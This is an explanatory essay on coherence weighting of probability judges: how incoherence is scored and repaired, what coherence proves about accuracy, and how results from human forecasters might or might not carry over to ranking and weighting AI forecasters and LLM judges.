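# Does coherence weighting of human judges transfer to ranking AI judges?

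## What is coherence weighting, and what would it mean to apply it to AI judges?

Coherence weighting is a method for combining probability estimates from several judges. Each judge estimates a few logically related probabilities, and the group's average gives more weight to judges whose estimates are more consistent with the laws of probability. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or the judges' past accuracy. Psychologists and decision analysts developed it using human forecasters. It is a newer question whether it also works for AI judges, meaning AI systems that supply a probability or a verdict, including those that grade other systems' answers.

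### Coherence and accuracy

A judge's probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another, whether or not they are accurate. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, defines a set of estimates as coherent if and only if a single probability distribution over the events implies all of them. Accuracy, which psychologists also call correspondence, is closeness to what is true or what happens.

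A coherent forecast can be less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose one person gives rain tomorrow a 100% chance and a dry day 0%, while a neighbour gives rain 5% and a dry day 90%. The neighbour's probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 95%, but if the day turns out dry, they are much closer to the truth. The Brier score measures this accuracy. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not, so lower is better. The first person scores 1, the worst possible, and the neighbour scores about 0.006. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

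A judge who knew every answer would assign probability 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one, and those estimates would obey the laws of probability. Incoherence therefore proves that at least one estimate is inaccurate, and the size of the incoherence sets a minimum on the error. Coherence proves much less about accuracy. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No set of questions would reveal a contradiction in that forecaster's estimates.

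Five laws do most of the work in the research on AI:

- Complements: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- The conjunction bound: P(A and B) is no larger than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no smaller than P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- The product rule: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).
- Total probability: P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

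The choice of probability laws to test matters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) points out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the tests for complements and total probability while knowing nothing. This coherence is incidental because it comes from a habit of answering. The same forecaster fails the product rule, which requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and additivity, which requires 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because it still answers 0.5 in both cases. Testing a mixture of laws therefore makes it harder to pass by accident.

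### From estimates to weights

The first step is to ask each judge for several probabilities that are related by the laws of probability. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which students rated how likely four statements were to be true on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Each student's four ratings could be checked against each other even if the student did not know the answer.

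The next step is repair: replacing the judge's numbers with the nearest coherent set. (The literature calls this "coherentizing".) "Nearest" means the set that requires the smallest total of squared changes. The distance from the original numbers p to the repaired numbers y is the judge's incoherence score, ι (iota):

ι = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]

A fully coherent judge has ι = 0. The score needs no correct answers, so it is label-free.

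Repair also keeps the final average coherent. Predd and colleagues give an example in which three judges, Alice, Bob and Chris, estimate the probabilities of p, q, and "p and q". Chris gives 0.95, 0 and 0.6, which makes "p and q" likelier than q alone. Alice and Bob are coherent, but the plain average of all three judges puts q at 0.10 and "p and q" at about 0.27, so Chris's estimates have made the average incoherent. Replacing them with the nearest coherent set, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3, changes the averages for q and "p and q" to 0.20 and about 0.17, which are coherent. This always works, because the average of coherent sets is itself coherent.

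Collins and colleagues then compare three functions for converting ι into a weight. All three give a smaller weight to a larger ι, and the weighting strength, β, sets how fast the weight falls as ι increases.

| Function | Weight of judge i | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | e^(−β × ιᵢ) | Depends only on the judge's own score |
| Standardized linear difference | ((largest ι − ιᵢ) / largest ι)^β | Depends on the spread of scores; the least coherent judge always gets 0 |
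| Rank | (1 / rank of ιᵢ)^β | Depends only on the order of the judges, however small the gaps |

The exponential function comes from Wang and colleagues' 2011 paper *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, which used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. The linear function comes from Karvetski and colleagues' 2013 paper *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. With β = 0 every judge counts equally, and with a very large β only the most coherent judge counts.

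The last step is to average the judges' repaired probabilities by multiplying each one by its judge's weight, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the weights.

### Three judges

Suppose A is the event that one team wins a league and B is the event that its rival wins. A and B can't both happen, so P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B). Three judges give the following estimates.

| Judge | P(A), P(B), P(A or B) | After repair | ι | Weight (exponential, β = 10) |
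| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | no change | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Judge 2's first two numbers add up to 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the third. The smallest correction splits the gap evenly, subtracting 0.1 from both P(A) and P(B) and adding 0.1 to P(A or B). Judge 3's first two numbers add up to 0.4 less than the third, and the correction again spreads the gap over all three numbers.

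The pooled P(A) is (1 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.33) / 1.28, or about 0.55. With equal weights it would be 0.44. The weighting moves the panel toward Judge 1, which helps only if A is true. If the first team wins, the squared error on A falls from 0.31 to 0.20, but if it does not, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.30. We can't tell from this calculation which will happen, so the method relies on the coherent judges being on the right side more often over many questions.

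The choice of function and strength also matters, at least in a panel this small. At β = 1, the exponential function gives a pooled P(A) of 0.46, close to the equal-weight result, while the rank function gives 0.50 and the linear function gives 0.56. By β = 100, all three return Judge 1's answer of 0.6.

Real AI systems make the same kind of error, though a smaller one. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall into various ranges. In one case, which they picked as particularly incoherent, the system gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. That is 0.0334 more than the sum of the two, which makes ι about 0.019. Under the exponential function with β = 10, the system would keep 82% of full weight.

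### Why anyone would want this for AI

Most ways of weighting judges by quality need either a track record or an extra test with known answers. Coherence weighting needs only two or more related estimates, which is an advantage for AI systems in two situations.

One is forecasting far ahead. A question about 2036 cannot tell us today which system to trust. Testing on past questions is an imperfect substitute, because the system may have met the answers in its training data, and because some kinds of question have no useful past. Coherence, by contrast, is measurable the same afternoon. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years out. (Their score is arbitrage profit, the gain a bettor could guarantee by betting against the system's probabilities.)

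The other is answers that people cannot check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether such answers are consistent with one another. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and anyone can see this without knowing much about football. The paper also tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain positions should not have changed the program's estimate of the winning chances, but it shifted the estimate by as much as 69%. At least one of the two estimates had to be wrong, even though no human could have said which was right.

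Forecasting may be close to this point. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI models level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The objection is fair as to who is ahead, but it matters less here, because even rough parity means that human opinion is no longer an obvious yardstick for AI forecasts.

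Testing an AI system also takes little effort. In the experiment with the moon landing question, 58 participants each had to give 240 ratings, whereas Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers.

It is harder to say what counts as one judge when the judge is an AI system. A person remembers earlier questions, but an AI system that gets each question in a fresh session does not. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 related questions to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, its incoherence nearly disappeared. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that it is unclear whether a system's probabilities should agree across different roles, such as a weather forecaster in one prompt and an economist in another, and suggests testing within one role at a time. An AI system's incoherence score therefore depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the system.

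### Ranking, weighting and flagging

"Using coherence to judge AI systems" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Ranking AI judges by coherence means measuring each system's average incoherence over many questions and preferring the system with the lowest. This works only if the more coherent systems are the more accurate ones.

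Weighting combines several systems in a panel, as in the example with three judges. A judge's weight can be based on its ι on the question being judged (same-question coherence) or its average ι on all other questions (other-question coherence). Collins and colleagues call these endogenous and exogenous. Other-question weights hardly change from one question to the next, so they amount to a soft version of ranking. Same-question weights vary more, so a mediocre system can get the most weight on a question where its answers are coherent.

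Flagging needs only one system. It means treating that system's incoherent answers as suspect and either sending them to a person or discarding them. Fluri and colleagues point out that a violation shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Flagging is useful to the extent that a system's errors are concentrated in the answers that contradict each other.

Ranking can easily succeed even when flagging fails. Suppose newer systems are both more coherent and more accurate because their developers trained them better. Ranking would then work, but flagging would be worthless if the incoherence that remains inside each system came from accidents of wording unrelated to which questions it gets wrong. This is plausible, since Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

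### Judges that give verdicts

Many AI judges never state a probability and only say which of two answers is better. For these judges, coherence means that the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places, and that the preferences contain no cycles, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Andrews shows that probabilities and preferences each have a set of rules that a judge satisfies exactly when some consistent set of beliefs or goals could explain its answers, but warns that those beliefs and goals "could both be terrible".

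Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, turned the two requirements into scores that need no human labels. They gave each AI judge six answers to a question and had it compare all 15 pairs in both orders. The first score is the share of pairs where the two verdicts disagree. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The second score closely resembles ι, since both measure the distance to the nearest coherent set.

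Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, an older statistic, counts cycles directly. It equals 1 minus the ratio of three-way cycles to the largest number possible. Comparisons among six cases can contain at most 8 such cycles, so a judge with 2 of them scores 0.75. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the coefficient to AI judges that rank people for housing or emergency care. As Pokharel and colleagues note, it cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1.

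Coherence is also different from repeatability. A judge that always puts an event at 60% and its opposite at 60% is repeatable but incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five attempts for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, but was still incoherent. Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small open-weight judges and found that their verdicts were highly stable across repeats but had only limited agreement with human ratings.

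If a judge's preference for one text drifts from 51% to 49%, its probability has hardly changed, but its verdict has flipped. Flips should therefore be most common on nearly tied pairs, where they are weak evidence about the judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found this pattern when six AI judges compared school texts for readability. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on just 22% of all pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two ranked the texts about equally well, with correlations to the teachers' ranking of 0.68 and 0.69. Comparing these two models by their raw share of flipped verdicts would therefore have greatly overstated the difference in how well they ranked the texts.

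## What can coherence prove about accuracy?

An incoherent judge must have at least a certain amount of error, but being coherent does not limit how large a judge's error can be. Both results follow from a theorem that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937.

### De Finetti's theorem

A judge's probabilities can be treated as prices. A judge who gives rain a probability of 0.3 must then sell anyone a 30-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and must buy such tickets at the same price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. De Finetti proved that a judge's probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

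The theorem also has a geometric form. Each way the facts could turn out can be written as a point, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. A statement A and its opposite have two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible outcomes. For example, weighting the first outcome 70% and the second 30% gives (0.7, 0.3). On a graph, all such averages form the straight line between the two outcomes.

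More statements give a shape with more dimensions. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use the statements "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". These have four possible outcomes, and the mixtures fill a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner. Each face corresponds to one law, for example that "warm and rainy" can't be more likely than "rainy". Because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture, the shape is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

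The betting form and the geometric form agree. If a judge's probabilities are a mixture of outcomes, any set of bets at those prices breaks even on average over that mixture, so it can't win in every outcome. If they are not a mixture, the winning bets come from the repair (the nearest coherent set of probabilities). The bettor backs each statement whose probability the repair raises and bets against each one whose probability it lowers, staking the size of the change.

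Suppose Judge Q gives A 0.3 and not-A 0.5. The nearest coherent pair is 0.4 and 0.6, each 0.1 higher, so the bettor buys a tenth of a ticket on each. The tickets cost 3 + 5 = 8 cents and pay 10 cents whether A is true or false. The guaranteed profit is $0.02, which equals the square of the incoherence score, ι² = 0.1² + 0.1². In general, these bets earn at least ι².

Andrews points out that, because the theorem works in both directions, a judge with no Dutch book against it will pass every other coherence test of the same answers. It may still be incoherent on new questions. Andrews and Sarkar note that their incoherence measure can rise but never fall as events are added, and the same is true of ι. Scores are therefore comparable only between judges who answered the same questions.

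### The error inequality

Let p be the judge's probabilities, p* the repaired version, and v the list of 1s and 0s for what is actually true. Then:

|p − v|² ≥ ι² + |p* − v|²

The left side is the judge's total squared error, which is the Brier score times the number of estimates. The last term is the error left after repair. The proof has three steps:

1. The true outcome is itself coherent, since v is one of the corners of the coherent shape.
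2. Of all points in the shape, p* is the nearest to p. Imagine moving from p* in a straight line toward v, which stays inside the shape because the shape is convex. If the angle at p* between the direction of p and the direction of v were less than 90 degrees, the first small step would come closer to p, and p* would not have been the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees.
3. The points p, p* and v form a triangle. With a right angle at p*, Pythagoras gives |p − v|² = ι² + |p* − v|². With a wider angle, the side from p to v is longer still.

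*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the same inequality for a family of distances, each corresponding to a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a measure of accuracy on which judges expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The paper proves that for any such rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent forecast has such an alternative. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti had already used the Brier score version as a second definition of coherence, alongside the one based on bets.

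### Repair never hurts the total

Repairing the probabilities reduces squared error by at least ι², which can't be negative, so the repaired probabilities are never further from the truth than the originals. No other forecast can reduce squared error by more than ι² in every outcome, because its average reduction over the mixture of outcomes that makes up p* is at most ι².

Predd and colleagues, in their paper on pooling forecasts, found this gain in real forecasts. They applied a fast approximation of repair to each judge's forecasts in five groups of people, and the average Brier score improved in all five. For MBA students forecasting share prices it fell from 0.309 to 0.273, and for Houston homeowners asked about house prices and pollution it fell from 0.318 to 0.257. Both groups still scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would have earned, so contradictions were only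 part of their problem.

The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so the error on a single answer can rise. If A is false, repair moves Judge Q's estimate for A from 0.3 to 0.4, which raises the squared error on A from 0.09 to 0.16. The error on not-A falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the total still falls, but the repair hurts anyone who cares only about A.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves a limit on what coherence can show about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. However many related questions one adds as checks, the answers alone can't prove any miscalibration on one chosen question unless its answer is a logical certainty, because the errors might be in the answers to the added questions.

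### Incoherence sets a floor under error

Dropping the last term of the inequality leaves |p − v|² ≥ ι². A judge's Brier score is therefore at least ι² divided by the number of estimates.

This floor is often very low. In the stock-return example from Andrews and Sarkar, ι was about 0.019, so the floor on the Brier score for those three estimates is about 0.0001. The systems in that study had average Brier scores of around 0.2, so even in this unusually incoherent case, the floor is less than a thousandth of a typical score.

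The inequality also assumes that every estimate is about a plain event. This matters for AI tests because the product rule and the law of total probability involve conditional probabilities, for which the set of coherent estimates is not convex. For example, the estimates (1, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 1, 0.2) for P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) are both coherent, but their average, (0.6, 0.6, 0.2), breaks the product rule because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails.

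There are at least two ways around this. Paleka and colleagues cancel all bets on a conditional question if its condition is false. Their arbitrage profit is then the amount by which some rival forecast is sure to improve on the judge's logarithmic score. This score penalises a judge by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, instead compares two methods of getting the same probability. Potash asked seven AI systems for the probability directly, asked in separate calls for the component probabilities that the law of total probability combines, and measured the gap between the two results in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The gap can't exceed the sum of the two methods' errors. If the direct answer is 0.6 and the components imply 0.4, the gap is 0.81, so at least one method is off by 0.4 or more in log-odds, but the gap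 doesn't show which one.

### Zero incoherence sets no ceiling

Now compare Judge Q with Judge P, who gives A 0.9 and not-A 0.1, and with a third judge who always answers 50%.

| Judge | A, not-A | ι² | Squared error if A is false | Squared error if A is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Always 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

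If A is false, ranking by incoherence puts P above Q even though P's error is almost five times as large. Q's error of 0.34 consists of 0.02 from incoherence and 0.32 that remains after repair, so only 6% of it, and none of P's, can be detected without knowing whether A is true. Incoherence scores don't depend on the facts, so the ranking is the same if A is true, but in that case it is correct.

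Kato therefore reads a score of zero as "not refuted", never as "calibrated". Conversely, incoherence in every case doesn't prove that the answers to any one question are miscalibrated. Suppose a judge gives A either 0 or 1, is always right about it, and gives not-A 0.5 every time. If A is true half the time, the answers to each question match the frequencies perfectly, yet the two answers never add up to 1. Kato also gives a four-case example in which the average distance from coherence is 3/16 but the answers prove question-by-question miscalibration of only 1/16, so an audit that reported the distance as miscalibration would overstate what it had shown by a factor of three.

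A judge who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks in Paleka and colleagues, including the complement check and the paraphrase check, which repeats a question in different words. A judge who split probability evenly over all the basic outcomes and summed the probabilities correctly would pass all ten without knowing any more about the questions.

### When ranking by incoherence works

For a pair of complements like this one, total error is ι² plus the error left after repair. (More complicated sets of statements can have a little extra error.) Ranking judges by ι therefore works if the error left after repair rises with ι across the judges being compared. The ranking would also hold if that error fell by less than ι² rose, but when ι² is 6% of total error, or a thousandth of it, the fall would have to be very small.

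No theorem guarantees this condition. A judge with any given ι can have repaired probabilities close to the truth or far from it, so whether the condition holds is an empirical question about each population of judges. It may hold for students answering trivia questions and fail for a set of AI systems, or the reverse.

Coherent judges are plausibly more accurate, because coherence is easier for people who know the answer. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was first on the moon will give all four statements about the moon landing probabilities near 0 or 1, which are consistent with almost no effort, while someone guessing has to make four uncertain probabilities consistent with each other.

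But learning can also make a judge less coherent. A judge might start with 0.5 for both A and not-A, see good evidence against A, lower that estimate to 0.3, and forget to change the other. The judge now has the same estimates as Judge Q. If A is false, the squared error has fallen from 0.50 to 0.34, while ι has risen from 0 to 0.14. Babic, a decision scientist, argues that comparisons of rationality among incoherent agents are unduly sensitive to luck. I think the example shows why that worry is reasonable for any single question, though such luck should matter less over hundreds of questions.

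### Other scores can change the order

Even the ranking by incoherence depends on which of several measures of distance from coherence we use. The arbitrage profit of Andrews and Sarkar is the smallest amount c such that changing each estimate by at most c can make the whole set coherent. Suppose two judges answer the same two unrelated pairs of complements. The first judge's pairs add up to 1.24 and 1, and the second judge's both add up to 1.2. The second judge looks better by arbitrage profit (0.10 against 0.12), which here depends only on the worst violation. The first looks better by ι (0.17 against 0.20), which combines all the violations.

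Coherence measures can also disagree when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, and they have the same ι, but the logarithmic arbitrage score of Paleka and colleagues is about 0.01 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

The right measure of incoherence depends on how accuracy will be scored. Hess and Levine stress that repairing incoherent estimates is guaranteed to improve accuracy when the repair minimizes a distance derived from the scoring rule in use, and that a mismatch can make accuracy worse. For example, suppose A and B can't both happen, and a judge gives estimates of 0.01 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.81 for "A or B". Least-squares repair changes these to 0.11, 0.6 and 0.71. If B happens, the total squared error falls from 0.286 to 0.256, as guaranteed, but the logarithmic penalty rises from 0.91 to 0.97. *Degrees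 of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues more broadly that the amount a bettor could win is not a good measure of how well a set of probabilities guides practical decisions, and that proper scoring rules are better.

The choice of incoherence measure also affects how well incoherence tracks accuracy in practice. Paleka and colleagues scored the same AI forecasts by arbitrage and by a "frequentist" measure, which counts how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a coherent forecaster working from random samples. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between violations of the law of total probability and the Brier score was 0.20 with arbitrage and 0.77 with the frequentist measure. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was close to zero with both measures.

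Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate noise, meaning gaps that come and go with the wording, from gaps that persist. DeepSeek V4-Pro ranked third of the seven systems for coherence by average gap, and GLM 5.3 tied for fifth. By persistent gap, GLM 5.3 ranked third and DeepSeek V4-Pro fifth. DeepSeek's answers were exact on most items but consistently off on a few, and those few count heavily because the persistent score squares the gaps. The two systems' uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, so I wouldn't put much weight on the new order either.

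## How well has coherence weighting worked with people, and why?

No theorem guarantees that more coherent judges are more accurate, so the case for coherence weighting rests mainly on experiments with people. In most of these experiments, the weighted average of a group's estimates was closer to the truth than the plain average. The gain was largest when a judge's weight on a question came from their coherence on that question. It was much smaller, and sometimes absent, when the weight came from their other answers.

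### Repair, averaging and weights

A coherence-weighted average can beat a typical judge's raw estimates because the estimates were adjusted to make them coherent, because they were averaged, or because more coherent people got more weight. Published gains often combine these effects, but only the effect of the weights shows whether coherence can identify good judges.

Predd and colleagues improved group forecasts without using any coherence weights. They studied 160 people in five groups: 47 MBA students forecasting share prices, 31 students forecasting economic indicators, two sets of basketball fans forecasting Houston Rockets games, and 17 Houston homeowners. Each person judged 34 events, of which 24 were compounds such as "p and not q". Averaged over the five groups, the raw estimates had a Brier score of 0.267. Repairing each person's estimates separately lowered it to 0.232, plain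 averaging without repair lowered it to 0.225, and pooling everyone's estimates and repairing them together lowered it to 0.209.

The error inequality guarantees that repair will reduce squared error, so the fall from 0.267 to 0.232 was expected. Repair also improved slope, which the inequality does not cover. Slope is the average probability that people gave to true events minus the average they gave to false ones, so it measures how well they told the two apart. Repairing each person's estimates separately raised the slope in all five groups, for example from 0.129 to 0.210 among the homeowners. Repairing the whole pool at once improved slope less in four of the five groups.

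The same researchers extended this method in Predd and colleagues' 2008 paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. Their version lets each expert choose which events to judge, and they reported "competitive forecasting gains" over rival ways of combining forecasts. Collins and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that coherence weighting improves forecasts about sport and the economy. The scores above come from an earlier version that weighted everyone equally, so they are evidence only for repair and averaging.

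Wang and colleagues made a cleaner test of the weights in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They used data on the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, who gave roughly 30 estimates each. They compared weighted repair with unweighted repair, which isolates the effect of the weights. The weighted version was significantly more accurate and took about as long to compute. But the researchers used two measures of a judge's credibility, so the gain may not come from incoherence alone. Also, with half a million estimates even a tiny gain can be statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that the weights helped than that they helped a lot.

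*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski and colleagues, reported a larger figure. Its two studies asked each person for extra, logically related estimates and used these to repair the person's answers and set the weights. Repair and weighting together improved on a simple equal-weighted average by up to 30%. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, describes the weights in that work as bringing a further substantial improvement after repair.

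Measuring coherence need not take many extra questions. Olson and Karvetski's *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* (2013) took sets of estimates in which only one probability was of real interest and used the rest to measure coherence. Two additional estimates per question were enough. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), by Fan, Budescu and colleagues, tested repair and several kinds of coherence weights both on probabilities that people stated directly and on probabilities that the researchers derived from relative judgments, such as how many times more likely one thing is than another.

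### General knowledge

Collins and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by first repairing every estimate, then comparing weighted and equal-weighted averages of the repaired estimates. Their first data set came from Karvetski and colleagues' 58 students, who answered the questions about the moon landing and 59 other topics. They computed each student's incoherence score from the additivity law alone.

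They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between an estimate and the truth. For statements that are either true or false, averaging several people's estimates cannot reduce this error. If two people give a true statement 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3, and their average estimate of 0.7 is also off by 0.3. The Brier score, which squares the errors, would improve from 0.10 to 0.09. Any improvement in mean absolute error over equal weights must therefore come from the weights, not from averaging.

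The researchers then simulated groups of up to 100 members by drawing students at random, with repeats allowed. They tried the three weighting functions at strengths of β = 1, 10 and 100, running each setting 1,000 times. With weights from the same question, every function beat equal weighting once a group had more than two members. Groups of about ten already got most of the benefit. In the best case, a group of 100 with the rank function at β = 100, the weights cut the error by 21.4%.

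That figure is an upper limit. It is the best of 3,600 combinations of experiment, group size, and the function, strength and source of the weights, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew the answers. The simulated groups of 100 came from only 28 or 30 real students. The paper's very small standard errors describe the precision of the simulation, not how much the results would change with new students.

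### Problems that supply the numbers

The second data set, from Wu and colleagues (2017), was much larger, with 2,858 participants. They were given a puzzle about an island with two species of turtle that look identical but differ in how often they carry certain forms of a gene. Half of the participants were told the share of each species and the frequency of each gene form within each species, and had to work out how common each gene form was overall and how likely a turtle with that form was to belong to a given species. The other half were given those overall frequencies and likelihoods, and had to work out the species shares and the frequencies within each species.

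Such problems have exact answers. Suppose 70% of turtles belong to the first species, and a gene form occurs in 90% of that species and 40% of the other. The share of all turtles with that form is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and the chance that a turtle with it belongs to the first species is 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84. For anyone who accepts the given numbers, the only coherent answer is the correct one.

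Collins and colleagues extended repair to these estimates, even though conditional probabilities make the coherent set non-convex and remove the usual guarantee. Coherence weights from the same question reduced the error by up to 38.0% compared with equal weighting. This improvement came even though equal weighting had already cancelled some of people's errors, which were both too high and too low on this task.

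### Professional analysts

An earlier experiment on a similar problem gave a different result. Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. Half used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies teach for weighing evidence, and the rest worked as they liked.

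The four probabilities should have added up to 1. On average they added up to 1.54 among the analysts who worked as they liked and 1.77 among those who used the method. The mean absolute error for all 50 analysts was 0.23. Repair lowered it to 0.15, a 35% reduction, and taking the plain average of all 50 repaired forecasts lowered it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. The coherence-weighted average did slightly worse than the plain one. (Simply dividing each analyst's four numbers by their sum, instead of using least-squares repair, would have given 0.13 before averaging, so the best form of repair isn't settled either.)

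Mandel and colleagues did not expect the weights to fail. Their explanation is that the task already contained all the information an analyst needed, whereas in the trivia experiments coherence was also some indication of who knew the facts. Repairing the judgments may therefore have captured most of the available benefit.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the turtle puzzle also contained all the necessary information and the weights worked well there. A likely reason is that the two teams measured incoherence against different laws. The turtle scores tested whether people's answers fitted Bayes' theorem, which gives the correct answer. The analysts' scores tested only whether four numbers added up to 1, which is possible without using any of the evidence. An analyst who gave each tribe 25% would have been perfectly coherent, with an error of about 0.135 against the model answers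 of 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. That error is smaller than the average analyst's after repair, even though the answer reflects no judgment about the detained man.

| Study | Judges | Effect of repair | Further effect of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predd and colleagues | 160 people in five groups | Brier score 13% lower | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | About 16,000 people on an election | Included in the comparison | Significant gain |
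| Mandel and colleagues | 50 intelligence analysts | Error 35% lower | Slight loss |
| Collins and colleagues, general knowledge | 58 students | Included in the comparison | Error up to 21.4% lower |
| Collins and colleagues, turtle puzzle | 2,858 people | Included in the comparison | Error up to 38.0% lower |

The percentages use different measures of error, so they can't be compared directly. Collins and colleagues list the analyst study among those that extended the coherence methods to new tasks, which is accurate for repair but not for the weights.

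### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues propose that coherence can go with accuracy for two different reasons.

The first, which they call the causal route, applies when the task is itself a probability calculation, as with the turtles. Applying the laws of probability correctly produces the right answer, so a low incoherence score is close to a direct measure of accuracy.

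In the diagnostic route, coherence is a by-product of knowledge. A student who knows that Neil Armstrong was first on the moon gives consistent ratings even without having heard of the additivity law. Here, coherence only helps an outsider guess who knew the right answer.

Real tasks usually mix knowledge and reasoning. Someone who is sure about Armstrong can work out by logic that Aldrin was not first, and a biologist who had studied a real island of turtles might remember the gene frequencies. Forecasting needs both knowledge of the world and skill in combining probabilities, so both routes may operate in it.

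The two routes call for opposite ways of asking the questions. If the causal route applies, the organiser should make the logic as clear as possible, since anything that helps people to be coherent also helps them to be right. If the diagnostic route applies, clear logic is a problem, because it lets people who know nothing about the moon landing give consistent answers.

### Why it helped to space the questions apart

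Karvetski and colleagues' data allow a test of this. In one experiment, 28 students rated all the statements on one topic before moving to the next. In the other, 30 students rated one statement from every topic before returning to any topic, so about 60 other ratings separated one answer about the moon landing from the next.

Collins and colleagues found that same-question weights worked better when the students' questions were spaced than when they were grouped. In simulated groups of two, the weighted average beat the equal-weighted one at least 82% of the time with spaced questions, compared with 59% with grouped questions. The weights helped in every simulated group once groups had 11 members with spaced questions, or 27 with grouped questions.

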